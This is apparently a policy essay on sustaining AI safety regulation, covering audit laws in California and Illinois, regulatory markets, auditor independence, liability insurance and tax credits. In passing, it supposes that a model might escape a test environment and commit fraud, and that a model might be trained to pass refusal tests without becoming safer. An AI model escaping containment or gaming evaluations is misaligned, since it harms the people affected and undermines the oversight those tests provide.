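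The companies mostly wanted a predictable process, which is not necessarily a demanding one. The Institute for Security and Technology found that OpenAI's blueprint described preemption in far more detail than the thresholds and measurements needed to make the rules work. Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, proposed an industry-funded watchdog like Finra, the private body that oversees American brokerage firms. Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026) reports that the administration was considering a similar body, but that it was unclear what kind of tests that body would require.

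Fear can also keep companies from publicly asking for rules they badly want. An adviser to several frontier developers said they seemed to be "walking on eggshells", and companies worried that pushing too hard for clarity might bring export controls or other retaliation. Once OpenAI had permission for a wide release, Altman called the negotiations "a very productive process". He may have meant it, but a company that expects to need the same officials' goodwill in a few months would probably say so anyway.

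Discretion may even appeal to companies on good terms with the president, which might prefer private negotiations to a rule that treats their rivals equally. The Department of War labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk in February, and some observers suspected that the June order singled it out. Companies out of favour have the most to gain from a formal process but the least influence over whether they get one. A company that plans far enough ahead to think it could be out of favour under the next president has a reason to want rules now.

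Early investment takes longer to give companies a stake, and the events in June showed how easily discretion can make that investment worthless. Anthropic published its first safety policy in 2023, yet it was the first company to lose its models. If developers don't know what evidence will satisfy the government, they can't safely build a business around producing it. Unpredictable discretion therefore seems better at creating demand for rules than at sustaining it. For that demand to last, the rules would have to arrive while companies still feared the alternative, and then reward investment in meeting them.

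### What Congress might do

*September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills in September. The November elections improved the prospects for binding rules, but less than the headlines might suggest. Lau and colleagues report that Democrats will have at least 259 House seats and 56 Senate seats in January. Most bills need 60 Senate votes to overcome a filibuster. Overriding a presidential veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, so Democrats would need 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate.

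The American AI Security Act has a Republican co-sponsor and a national security purpose, which should help its chances. If it does not pass before the new Congress convenes, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Gottheimer said in November that outside testing organisations lack the capacity and security clearances to replace government reviews. His bill would therefore give private evaluators less business than a law that accredited them, so fewer groups outside government would have a reason to defend it.

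The charter framework offers the industry even less. It would leave state laws in place, so developers would not get the single national rule that many of them want. Its early admirers included Lina Khan, former chair of the Federal Trade Commission, and the Tech Oversight Project, which campaigns against the power of large technology companies. They might sustain it without corporate help, but its survival would then depend on public anger at those companies rather than on anything the companies stood to lose.

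Democrats disagree among themselves about licensing and charters, and many proposals may not become law before the 2028 election cycle, according to the National Law Review. Until January 2029, Trump will control the export power that frightened developers. A new president could then renounce that power, removing developers' main reason for wanting a review law. If Congress passed such a law in 2027, evaluators and developers would have less than two years to invest in it before that could happen.

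## Evaluation markets and independent verifiers

The American AI Security Act would have government staff review AI models. A law that set up an evaluation market would give that work to private organisations, creating an industry that depends on the law. Illinois and California both passed laws in 2026 that could help such an industry grow, though neither adopted the full scheme the idea's inventors had in mind.

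### Hadfield and Clark's regulatory markets

In *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020), Jack Clark and Gillian Hadfield proposed that governments set the goals of AI regulation and let private regulators compete to achieve them. Hadfield is a legal scholar. Clark worked at OpenAI at the time and later co-founded Anthropic, which the scheme would bind.

*Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2026) proposes that the government choose the goal of a regulation and private regulators develop the method for meeting it. This division is meant to address two problems. Governments struggle to turn an aim such as "unbiased" into a test that an engineer can run. Industry standards bodies have the engineers, but most members of their technical committees work for companies that will use the standards, and deciding how much bias or risk to accept is a political choice.

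Their most detailed example is the risk that a frontier model helps someone make a biological weapon:

1. The government announces when it will start licensing private regulators, and a date by which every frontier developer must have a contract with one.
2. It sets the outcome. At first this might be a general principle, such as high confidence that a model would not make it easier for terrorists to produce dangerous toxins.
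3. A group of experts examines the applicants' methods and licenses those that meet the principle.
4. Each developer chooses a licensed regulator and pays for its services. It can switch to another later.
5. The government keeps checking the regulators' results, and can suspend or revoke the licence of one that fails.

A private regulator would have more power than an ordinary auditor because, with the government's authorisation, it could impose requirements on its clients and fine them. It might also build new tools, such as software that continually samples a bank's transactions and checks how the bank's AI systems perform. Hadfield and Clark consider investment in such tools a key reason to create the market, because they doubt that public agencies would build them.

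Developers would compare regulators on cost and efficiency. In theory they couldn't shop for a lenient one, because every licensed regulator would have to achieve the same outcome. This works if the government can measure the outcome. With self-driving cars, it could compare the accident rates of each regulator's clients. Biological attacks are too rare for that. Suppose a lax regulator's clients have a 1 per cent chance each year of contributing to an attack, and a strict regulator's clients have a 0.1 per cent chance. After ten years, there is a 90 per cent chance that the lax regulator still has a perfect record, compared with 99 per cent for the strict one.

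The government would therefore have to judge the regulators' methods directly, for instance by trying to break models they had approved. Hadfield and Clark expect the expert group to do this, and to add specific measures to the general principle as it learns. But the group would need many of the skills that are scarce in government, and that scarcity was one reason to create the market.

Numerical targets can make safety rules easier to enforce. Hadfield and Clark describe a Chinese standard that requires a model to refuse at least 95 per cent of a set of questions it should refuse, and no more than 5 per cent of a set it should answer. An agency with few experts could enforce that standard, but a developer could also train its model to pass the test without making it much safer.

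Private regulators might hold licences in many countries, which would spread their costs and help them survive a repeal in any one country. It would also give them less reason to fight for each country's law. An evaluator that earns $4 million of its $20 million revenue in one country would lose less from a repeal than one that earns all its revenue there.

### Ball's voluntary version

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, by Dean Ball, proposes a voluntary scheme that would protect member developers from lawsuits over customers' misuse of their models. A private body would audit each member once a year. The protection would not cover a developer that had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. It also would not cover harm from the developer's own use of a model, such as fraud committed by a model that escaped from a test environment.

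Mandatory and voluntary schemes give different groups a stake in keeping them. A mandate guarantees evaluators customers and makes developers pay for the evaluations. A voluntary scheme attracts only developers that expect to gain from it, so its members would lose something if it were repealed. But the evaluators' income then depends on how generous the legal protection is. Ball suggests that legislators could limit the protection to incidents that cause less than, for example, $500 million in damage. That would preserve more victims' rights, but it would also make the scheme less attractive to the developers most worried about a catastrophe.

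Ball's remedy for lenient evaluators is a collective penalty. If an evaluator loses its licence for ignoring violations, all its clients lose their protection, including those that behaved well. Suppose protection is worth $30 million a year to a developer, a lenient evaluator would save it $4 million a year, and getting certified elsewhere would take a year. If choosing the lenient evaluator adds 10 percentage points to the yearly chance of losing protection, the expected loss is $3 million, less than the saving, so the developer chooses the lenient evaluator. At 20 points, the expected loss is $6 million, so the developer chooses a stricter one.

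The threat to revoke a lenient evaluator's licence becomes less believable as the evaluator grows. If it certified most of the industry, doing so would expose many developers to lawsuits at once, and all of them would lobby to save it. Hadfield and Clark suggest that governments might limit each private regulator's market share, which would make it easier to close a bad one.

### What the laws and bills require

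CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) preserves the earlier versions of the California bill that Fathom backed. Under the original version, the state's attorney general would have designated private bodies to certify AI models. If someone sued over harm from a certified model, the court would have presumed that the developer took reasonable care unless the person suing rebutted that presumption. Legislators later removed the presumption.

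The governor signed the rest on 9 September 2026. According to the final text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), a state agency has until January 2028 to decide how to designate independent verification organisations, but no developer has to hire one. In a lawsuit over harm from an AI system, an audit that follows the agency's standards is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case.

He signed AB 1405, which regulates the auditors themselves, on the same day. From January 2029, nobody may sell or conduct a covered audit in California without registering with the state, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). Covered audits are roughly those that check whether a company has the controls it needs to comply with state law.

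Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) describes Illinois's SB 315 as the first American law to require third-party audits of large AI developers. The Federal FRONTIER Act, which Representative Jay Obernolte and colleagues introduced in July, would require independent audits nationwide. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) describes the bill's duties as varying with a developer's size, but does not specify who would hire the auditors or what the penalties would be.

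| | Who must be evaluated | Who chooses and pays the evaluator | Who sets the standard | What follows a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 813 (signed) | Nobody | Any developer that wants an audit; payment may not depend on the result | A state agency sets criteria for verifiers, which propose their own methods | No liability for missing a standard alone; a verifier can lose its designation |
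| California AB 1405 (signed) | Nobody; the law binds auditors | The client, which must use a registered auditor | State law, plus conduct rules for auditors | An auditor that breaks the rules can lose its registration and face legal action |
| Illinois SB 315 (signed) | Frontier developers with over $500 million in annual revenue, every year from 2028 | The developer | The law, plus the developer's own safety framework | Fines of up to $1 million, then up to $3 million |
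| FRONTIER Act (introduced) | The largest frontier developers | Not reported | Uniform national standards | Not reported |

The Illinois law gives evaluators guaranteed customers, but it doesn't require them to decide whether a model is safe. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) explains that the auditor checks whether the developer met its obligations under the law and whether its internal controls are good enough to keep it compliant. Those obligations include following a framework that the developer wrote. An auditor could therefore find a company fully compliant even if its framework was inadequate.

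Publicity may matter more than the fines. A developer with $500 million in annual revenue would lose 0.6 per cent of it to a $3 million fine. According to Carahsoft, a company that sells technology to governments, the developer has to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days and send the report to state officials. A bad report could put off customers or help someone who sues the company.

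California wrote rules for evaluators but created little demand for their services. Illinois created demand and let developers choose their auditors, subject to rules on competence and conflicts of interest that Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls detailed. The two states' laws may complement each other, because a developer that needs an auditor for Illinois could choose one that California has designated to show that the auditor is competent.

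### What developers stand to gain

The signed laws offer developers less of a credential, less predictability and less legal protection than the original proposals did.

Ball expects a credential to be worth most when developers try to sell companies in regulated industries AI systems that automate office work, and thinks it may influence developers more than an ordinary fine would. But California's agency must state prominently on its website that its standards are not an endorsement of any AI system. A hospital could still prefer a model that a designated verifier had examined, but the developer would have a harder time presenting the result as official approval.

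SB 813 makes regulation somewhat more predictable for companies. The agency must set up working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. Companies that take part will learn early what the state is likely to expect, and can argue for tests that suit their own methods. The agency must also, where practicable, accept audits that a company commissioned to meet similar requirements elsewhere. This rewards developers that get a good audit early, since they may not have to pay for a second one.

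Legal protection was the most valuable part of the exchange, and California removed most of it. Suppose a developer expects to pay $20 million a year in damages, and a yearly audit costs $5 million. If a presumption of reasonable care halved the damages, the developer would save $5 million a year after paying for the audit. If the audit were only "relevant" and reduced damages by a tenth, it would save $2 million, less than it cost. The developer would want the first law to survive but would have no financial reason to care about the second.

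Removing the presumption is a good idea for people who suffer harm, because they can then win a case without first rebutting a private certificate. But legislators who remove it need to offer developers another benefit or make the audit compulsory, and SB 813 does neither.

### Can so small a sector defend a regime?

Independent AI evaluation is still a tiny industry, and much of its money comes from donors. In 2024, METR, one of the best-known evaluators, announced about $17 million in funding from the Audacious Project, a philanthropic programme. By comparison, the Illinois audit rule covers only developers with annual revenue above $500 million. In 2026, Greg Brockman and his wife gave political causes about three times the amount of METR's grant.

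Many evaluators also can't use their money in the same way. American law forbids charities to campaign for or against candidates and limits how much they can lobby. Hadfield and Clark expect some non-profit evaluators to become companies once a mandate creates a market. As companies, they could spend more freely on politics and would have investors who want the mandate to last.

Even a profitable evaluation industry would find it hard to outspend its clients in lobbying over repeal. Suppose ten developers each buy one audit a year for $2 million. Evaluators would earn $20 million in revenue and, at a 20 per cent margin, $4 million in profit. If they expected the law to last indefinitely and used a discount rate of 10 per cent, those future profits would be worth about $40 million to them today. Repeal would save the developers the full $20 million a year, which is worth $200 million on the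 same assumptions, before counting any delays or repairs that the audits cause.

This imbalance doesn't depend on the invented figures. An evaluator's profit is only part of the fee its client pays, so if developers get nothing from an audit, they will always have more to gain from repeal than evaluators have to lose. The evaluators' employees also have a stake, but many could find jobs at AI developers, possibly for more money. More frequent tests would enlarge the evaluation sector without changing the imbalance. A Massachusetts proposal for evaluations every four months would triple both the number of audits in the example and the amount developers pay for them.

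A small evaluation sector can still help defend a law. Repeal requires a legislature to act, so evaluators may only have to persuade a few legislators to block it. They also know what the tests have found, and hearing that the last round uncovered a serious flaw gives a legislator a better reason to keep the law than a donation would. Evaluators can also work with others that benefit from their reports, such as insurers and business customers. These allies, and any developers that valued the credential, would matter more than the evaluators' own money.

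Large professional firms could quickly change the size of the sector. Deloitte, one of the world's biggest accounting and consulting firms, bought Gryphon Scientific in 2024. Anthropic had hired Gryphon the year before to test whether its models could help people build biological weapons. AB 1405 also makes it easier for accountants to enter the market by exempting licensed ones who meet certain conditions from some of its reporting and independence rules. Big accounting firms have experienced lobbyists and relationships with legislators. However, AI audits would be a small part of their income, and they might not want to annoy developers that buy other services from them.

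The rules for auditors can also give established evaluators an advantage to defend. The California agency that would administer AB 1405 put the cost at $5 million to $10 million a year, according to the California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405* (2025), an analysis of an earlier version of the bill. If 20 registered auditors had to cover that cost through fees, each would pay $250,000 to $500,000 a year. A large accounting firm could easily afford this, but a new evaluator with six employees might not be able to. High fees would protect existing auditors from competition and leave developers with fewer to choose from.

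### When the client chooses the examiner

All three signed laws let the developer choose its evaluator, so an evaluator that wants to be hired again has a reason to please the developer. SB 813 forbids payments that depend on the result, but a developer can still pay in full for a critical report and hire someone else the next year. An early version of AB 1405 would have barred auditors from taking a job with a company for 12 months after auditing it. The signed version bars them from seeking or accepting such a job only while they are taking part in the audit.

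The best evidence of how much this matters comes from pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) reports a two-year experiment run with the state's pollution regulator. Plants with the potential to pollute heavily had to submit an outside audit every year, and each plant chose and paid its own auditor.

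The researchers randomly chose 233 of 473 plants for a different auditing system. They assigned auditors to these plants at random and paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central fund. Independent engineers repeated some of the auditors' measurements to check them. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate. The other plants continued to choose and pay their own auditors.

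Under the old system, auditors reported that 7 per cent of plants exceeded the legal limit for particulates, the fine particles in smoke. The researchers' own measurements showed that 59 per cent did. Many of the false readings were just below the limit. Auditors in the new system were 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a plant complied. Some auditors worked under both systems and were more honest in the new one, so having more honest auditors does not fully explain the difference. The plants responded by reducing their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations.

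The researchers changed several things together, so the experiment can't show how well random assignment would work without the fixed fee or the repeat measurements. A legislature that copied only the cheapest part might get a much smaller improvement.

The figures also show how dishonest audits reduce the value of a credential. Only 41 per cent of plants met the particulate limit, but auditors passed 93 per cent. Even if every compliant plant passed, seeing a pass would raise a customer's confidence that a plant complied from 41 per cent to only 44 per cent. If the new system had reduced false passes for particulates by 80 per cent and nothing else had changed, a pass would have raised that confidence to about 80 per cent. A company that meets the standard should therefore want honest audits, because its certificate is nearly worthless without them.

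### Adapting the experiment to AI

AI evaluation lacks some of the conditions that made the Gujarat reforms work. An engineer can return to a chimney and measure the same pollutant again, but two competent teams may test the same model and honestly disagree about whether it would help a terrorist. Repeat checks could still catch an evaluator that skipped tests or misreported results. A regulator could also plant a hidden flaw in a model and see which evaluators find it.

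The small number of developers also makes random assignment harder. An auditor can't easily guess which of hundreds of plants it will audit next, but with five developers and four evaluators, each evaluator would examine every developer within a few years. It might then hope for employment or consulting work from a company it was going to examine anyway. Random assignment would therefore need a longer ban on such work than the one in AB 1405.

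Assignment also removes some of the competition that Hadfield and Clark wanted. An evaluator guaranteed a quarter of the work has little reason to invest in better tests. The government could keep some competition by giving more assignments to evaluators that did well in the repeat checks. They would then compete to find real problems rather than to please the developer. This would work only if the government could tell which evaluator was right, so it would need its own experts.

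### Who would defend an honest audit?

How evaluators are paid affects what they are willing to say in politics. An evaluator that depends on developers for work can safely defend the audit requirement, since its clients already know that it benefits from the requirement. It takes a greater risk if it tells a legislative committee that the tests are too easy or that a particular developer hides information. When a central fund pays and the government assigns the work, the evaluator can say these things without losing a client, but it may become reluctant to criticise the government.

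Anthropic's proposal for a common fund in California would move the state in this direction. However, opponents could cut the fund's budget without repealing the law. A levy on developers offers some protection if the law sends the money directly to evaluators. Under AB 1405, by contrast, auditors' registration fees go into a special fund, and the agency can spend the money only when the legislature appropriates it.

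Fewer developers would probably support the regime if audits were honest. In Gujarat, the old audit system passed 93 per cent of plants on particulates, and all of them had some reason to prefer it to a stricter one. Honest auditors would have passed 41 per cent at the same pollution levels. Those plants would have had a reason to defend the system because their certificates would have been worth more, but the other 59 per cent would have had a reason to oppose it. Nearly every developer could support a lenient AI audit because it would cost little and find nothing wrong. If developers choose their own auditors, strong industry support for an audit law may therefore be a sign that the audits will be lenient.

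Frontier developers might split in a similar way. A developer that expected to pass a strict test its rivals expected to fail would benefit from central assignment of evaluators, even though it could no longer choose its own. Its support may be enough to sustain a strict regime if it is large and its lead lasts. If all the leading developers expected to fail, evaluators and public-interest groups would have to defend the regime against the whole industry.

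Legislators would find it easier to adopt central assignment before a client-paid market grows. Illinois developers will start choosing their auditors in 2028. After a few years, the auditors that clients like best will have the most business, and random assignment would take much of it away. These auditors would want to keep the audit requirement, but they would have a strong reason to join their clients in opposing a change in who chooses auditors.

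## Insurance, tax credits and government purchasing

AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* argues for making AI developers carry liability insurance rather than relying on independent verifiers, because an insurer promises to pay the victims if a model causes harm. A verifier that passes a dangerous model may lose its reputation, but it makes no such promise. Governments could also pay companies to act safely, through tax credits or public contracts.

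### How an insurer comes to want safety rules

An insurer sets its price in advance, so it profits from anything that later reduces claims. Suppose a developer pays $60 million a year for $1 billion of cover, and has a 5 per cent chance each year of a disaster that uses up the full $1 billion. The insurer expects to pay out $50 million a year. If it spends $2 million a year on inspections that cut the chance to 4 per cent, it expects to pay out $40 million and is $8 million better off.

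If an insurer pays for inspections that make a client safer, a competitor that paid for none can offer that client a lower premium when the policy comes up for renewal. An insurer may also lose clients if it demands more precautions than other insurers do. A law that requires the same precautions of everyone avoids both problems. American car insurers lobbied for compulsory airbags, and property insurers have pressed local governments for stricter building codes.

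Insurance can also make companies careless because they no longer bear their own losses, a problem economists call moral hazard. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Cristian Trout examines when insurers' efforts to prevent losses outweigh this problem. Trout now works at the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which sells AI insurance. In *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* (2026), he says he finished the research before joining and the company did not fund it.

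Insurers want fewer claims, which does not always mean less harm. Trout's article cites research on cyber insurers that reduced their clients' liability by hiring lawyers who buried damaging information. Insurers' incentives also depend on the legal standard. Under a negligence rule, courts often compare a company's conduct with normal practice in its industry. An insurer that covers the whole industry then has a reason to bring the worst clients up to the norm but not to raise the norm, because a higher norm would expose all its clients to more claims. Under strict liability, a developer pays for the harm it causes however careful it was, so better practice can only reduce what it owes.

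### When regulation by insurance works

Insurance can reduce harm only where companies already take too little care for some other reason. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* identifies several such reasons among frontier developers. They are racing for market share, and their rivals benefit from safety research without paying for it. They could also cause more damage than they could pay for, which lawyers call being judgment-proof.

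Whether insurers correct this depends on the client, the risk, the insurer and the insurance market. Insurers put more effort into a few large clients than into many small ones, and industry insiders told Trout that policies above about $100 million get far more attention. Insurers also pay more attention to catastrophic risks, since they can't wait for claims data if one accident could ruin them. In studies of pollution insurance, cover for small, frequent pollution sometimes made matters worse, while cover for disasters such as oil spills appeared to reduce harm. Insurers deal badly with crime and with harm that appears decades later, as it did with asbestos. Their weakness with crime is serious for AI, where one of the main fears is that a criminal will use a model to build a weapon.

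The insurer should specialise in one industry and face little competition, so that it keeps the benefits of its safety research. Ideally it would be a mutual, meaning that its policyholders own it. Nearly all the prominent cases of insurers acting like regulators involve mutuals, because their policyholders profit when claims fall.

Trout uses these conditions to distinguish a bad insurance mandate from a good one. The bad one covers many developers and business users for all kinds of harm, with limits of about $100 million. Insurers would exclude catastrophes if the law let them, and the largest companies would insure themselves through captives, subsidiaries that insure only their parent. The good mandate covers only the few frontier developers and only named catastrophes. It requires at least about $2 billion of cover and bars captives that serve a single company.

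Nobody sells that much cover today. Insurers told Trout that a few of them might offer up to a few hundred million dollars, at an annual premium of 6 to 10 per cent of the limit, but that the market would probably fail much beyond $500 million. In October 2026 Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle* reported that Munich Re, a large reinsurer, covered errors by AI models up to $50 million, a fortieth of what the mandate would require. Trout proposes encouraging developers to form a mutual, with the threat that the insurance industry would otherwise have to set up a joint underwriting association, in which insurers share a risk that none of them wants alone.

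Daniel Schwarcz, a law professor, and Josephine Wolff, a professor of cybersecurity policy, object that insurers will struggle to tell a careful developer from a careless one. Trout partly concedes this. Premiums would still reflect a developer's size and the industries it serves, which might slow the spread of risky systems but would not reward care. To reward care, insurers would have to refuse cover to developers that lacked particular safeguards, much as cyber insurers require stronger login security. They would then have the same difficulty as any regulator in knowing which safeguards work.

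A milder alternative would make frontier developers jointly responsible for damage that one of them caused but could not pay for. Oxford Law Blogs (2025) argues that this would give them a reason to monitor one another and perhaps form a mutual by themselves. Trout doubts it would be enough. Congress made American nuclear operators share one another's excess losses in 1975, but they did not form a mutual until after the Three Mile Island accident four years later.

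### Who would fight for the mandate

Members of a mutual could have reason to support compulsory insurance even if none was safer than the rest. Suppose the mutual's inspections cut the yearly chance of an industry disaster by one percentage point, and a disaster at any developer would cost every other developer $10 billion in lost business. Each member would then gain $100 million a year on average. But a member that left while the others stayed would keep most of this gain and save its premiums. A developer might therefore defend the mandate to keep its rivals in the mutual. It would do so only if it took the risk of disaster seriously, and Trout thinks founders in this industry are prone to overconfidence.

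The most enthusiastic supporters so far are companies that hope to sell insurance. *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* (Trout, Kvist and Dattani, 2026) proposes a mutual insurer that would enforce standards, review incidents and pool safety research. Kvist and Dattani co-founded the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, where Trout works, so all three have a professional interest in a larger AI insurance market. Testudo, another specialist AI insurer, and brokers such as Marsh Risk could also gain. But a mutual might take business from these firms unless it hired them to assess risks or manage claims.

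Some supporters would care more about sales of AI than about safety. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (Allen, 2026) proposes policies to build an insurance market that would speed up the use of AI. Banks and hospitals that can't insure themselves against a model's mistakes might well support those policies.

Frontier developers want insurance but may not want to be required to buy it. Anthropic warned investors that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident, according to National Law Review's *Anthropic’s IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question*. Testudo's chief executive told reporters that the biggest AI companies would buy billions of dollars of cover if anyone sold it. Some people in the industry want the government to pay for losses above a certain size. *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, a Centre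 for the Governance of AI paper, lists such a backstop among the tools that catastrophic risks may need, alongside a developers' mutual. A developer that supported both might mainly want the backstop, which would shift its worst losses to taxpayers.

Ordinary insurers would probably resist a joint association because it would force them to take on risk they are trying to shed. By mid-2026 they had filed 2,369 exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies across 49 states, according to Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic’s IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures*. The largest technology companies would dislike the ban on captives because it would take away their cheapest way to comply. Injured people and their lawyers would welcome a guaranteed source of compensation but oppose any cap on liability that came with it.

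Insurers could also lobby for limits on liability, which would reduce claims but hurt victims. Trout replies that lawyers for injured people push back, that courts tend to award more when a defendant is insured, and that a study of American liability reforms in the 1970s and 1980s found surprisingly little influence from insurers. These points are somewhat reassuring, but none of those reforms concerned an insurer owned by the defendants.

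### Paying developers to be safe

Arbel (2026), in *Catalytic Regulation*, starts from the observation that the American government has little appetite for mandates on AI companies. Yonathan Arbel, a law professor at the University of Alabama, proposes rewards instead:

- A tax credit for safety research, modelled on the one that drew drug companies to rare diseases.
- A tax credit, of perhaps 10 per cent, for customers who buy certified AI systems.
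- An "AI Safety Charter" that would give leading companies priority in federal purchasing, faster security clearances and access to government data.
- Prestige, including a presidential medal for perhaps three organisations a year.

The research credit is meant to change how developers divide their money, not to relieve a shortage of it. Arbel's example is OpenAI, which promised its safety team 20 per cent of the computing power it had secured but, he writes, gave the team 1 or 2 per cent. He argues that companies have no reason to fight the measures, because the measures impose no compliance costs, don't slow development and "foreclose nothing".

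That is plausible for the research credit, which taxpayers pay for, but less plausible for the customers' credit. If two models cost the same and only one qualifies, the developer of the other has to cut its price by 10 per cent to compete. Developers of free open-weight models might also object, because a credit based on price would give their users nothing. All these developers would have reason to fight over certification, even if they accepted the credit in principle.

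The credit may also do little to improve safety. Arbel acknowledges that it is hard to separate safety research from work that makes models more capable. He thinks companies wouldn't bother to divert modest subsidies to capability research, which they already have strong reasons to fund. But even if companies divert nothing, a developer that already spends $200 million a year on safety would get $40 million from a 20 per cent credit without changing anything. Congress could limit the credit to spending above a past level, but developers that invested early would then get the least because their past spending was already high.

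Arbel's evidence for prestige has a similar weakness. Workplaces in a federal programme that recognises good safety practice have injury rates about half their industries' averages. But employers volunteer for the programme, and safe ones are the most likely to apply.

The main political objection to these payments is that companies may defend them and resist a later legal duty. If Congress made the same research compulsory and ended the credit, the developer above would lose $40 million a year, which would give it a new reason to oppose a safety law even though it would not have to change what it did. If Congress instead kept the credit but made it available only while the duty was in force, the developer would lose the money if the duty were repealed, so it would have a reason to defend both the credit and the duty. The payment therefore makes a later duty harder to pass unless legislators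 decide at the start how the payment will end.

Priority in public contracts is easier to withdraw, because a president can often change purchasing policy without asking Congress. It also loses value as more companies qualify. If all five leading developers held a charter, none would have priority over the others.

### Benefits first, obligations later

In policy sequencing, a government starts with benefits that build a coalition and imposes obligations once the coalition is strong enough to support them. *Policy sequencing toward decarbonization* (Meckling, Sterner and Wagner, 2017) describes this path in California and the European Union, where support for clean technology mostly came before a price on carbon. The support created businesses with an interest in further emissions cuts and made the technology cheaper, which lowered the cost of the later obligation. CITRIS's *How to beat the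 climate crisis?* sums up the idea as "carrots buy sticks" in its account of earlier work by Jonas Meckling and colleagues.

Meckling and colleagues also warn that companies may receive more public money than the policy needs to pay them, and that early choices may lock in the wrong technology. Legal Planet's *Step-by-Step* adds that subsidies get more expensive as the groups that receive them grow. Peng, in *What About Emissions?*, calls green industrial policy a possible "right place to start" but not enough on its own.

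Sequencing works best when the companies that receive the benefit also gain from the later obligation. A solar company that has grown on subsidies gains from a carbon price because its coal competitors have to pay it. Under Arbel's research credit, the same AI developer would receive the money and later bear the duty, which is like subsidising coal plants to become cleaner and hoping they will then lobby for a carbon tax. Payments to evaluators, insurers and makers of safety tools would be closer to the solar example, because a duty on developers would bring these firms customers.

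Pahle, Burtraw and colleagues (2017) argue in *What Stands in the Way Becomes the Way* that early policies should remove the barriers to stricter ones, which include high costs, powerful opponents, weak institutions and free riding by other countries. For AI, the first stage would therefore have to produce working tests and a competent agency as well as industry support. The government must also be able to stop or convert the payments when the second stage begins.

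Above all, sequencing takes time, because the new coalition has to catch up with an opponent that is also growing. Suppose safety firms earn $1 for every $500 that AI developers earn. If safety firms triple their revenue each year while developers double theirs, it takes almost six years to reach $1 for every $50. If both double, the ratio never changes. In Arbel's opening example, Volvo made the three-point seat belt standard in 1959, but federal law didn't require seat belts in new cars until nine years later. A similar delay for AI would be too long if the danger arrives within a few years.

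Legislators could shorten the wait by putting both stages in one law, with payments starting in 2027 and duties in 2029, for example. Opponents of the duties would then have to win a repeal instead of blocking a second bill. But they would also see the duties coming and fight the combined bill, which removes much of the political appeal of starting with benefits. Congress would also have to leave the details to an agency, because nobody can write good tests in 2027 for the models of 2029. For AI, combining the stages seems more realistic than waiting for a coalition to mature, though it needs more support at the outset.

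### Who gains a stake, and how soon

The times in this comparison are rough estimates, counted from the passage of a law or, for purchasing, from a change in policy.

| Instrument | Who gains a stake | How soon | What they would defend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compulsory catastrophe insurance | Specialist insurers and brokers; developers that fear a rival's disaster | One or two years for insurers; longer for developers, which must first see the insurer prevent losses | The duty to insure, and probably any cap on liability or government backstop |
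| Credit for safety research | Developers, including their safety teams | The first tax year | The payment, but not a duty that would replace it |
| Credit for buying certified systems | Certifiers, certified developers and their customers | Two or three years, since certification has to exist first | The certificate and the discount, though not necessarily a strict test |
| Priority in public contracts | Certified developers that sell to government | The first round of contracts | Their own place in the queue, for as long as officials honour it |

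## What environmental regulation shows

Half a century of environmental regulation provides evidence on whether companies will defend rules that cost them money. People who expect companies to do so often cite the worldwide ban on ozone-depleting chemicals, pollution permit trading, and laws that promote renewable energy. The ozone ban is the most encouraging example, but probably the hardest to repeat.

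### DuPont's change of side

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are gases that manufacturers used in refrigerators, spray cans and plastic foam. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland published a theory that CFCs rise into the stratosphere and release chlorine, which destroys the ozone that shields the Earth from ultraviolet light. DuPont, the world's largest producer, fought regulation while promising to stop making CFCs if credible evidence showed a threat to health.

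American CFC producers failed to prevent a 1978 ban on most CFC sprays in the United States. DuPont lost a third of its CFC business, according to Smith (1998), while European producers kept selling CFCs for sprays. *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997) reports an estimate that the ban cost American producers 20 per cent of the world market. The ban also left them with too many factories and little room to raise prices.

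DuPont's search for CFC replacements depended on the prospect of regulation. Smith puts its spending in the 1970s at $3 million to $4 million a year, while Falkner (2005), in *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection*, gives a much higher figure, about $70 million for the second half of the decade. In the early 1980s, new studies suggested that ozone damage would be smaller than scientists had feared, and the Reagan administration had little interest in new rules. DuPont then stopped funding the search, because customers would not pay more for a replacement while CFCs were legal.

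In 1985 British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. DuPont's scientists began a review in June 1986 and found that growing CFC production would cause significant ozone loss. That September, DuPont called for a worldwide limit on CFC emissions and said that alternatives could be on sale in about five years if there were incentives. A year later governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which required them to halve production by the end of the century.

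DuPont still did not want a complete ban. In February 1988 three senators asked it to keep its old promise, and on 4 March its chairman replied that the evidence did not justify dramatic cuts. A scientific panel then reported that the ozone shield had thinned by 2.3 per cent from 1969 to 1986, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Du Pont Will Stop Making Ozone Killer*. Later that month the chairman wrote again to say that the company would phase out CFCs entirely.

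### Profit, evidence and fear of American rules

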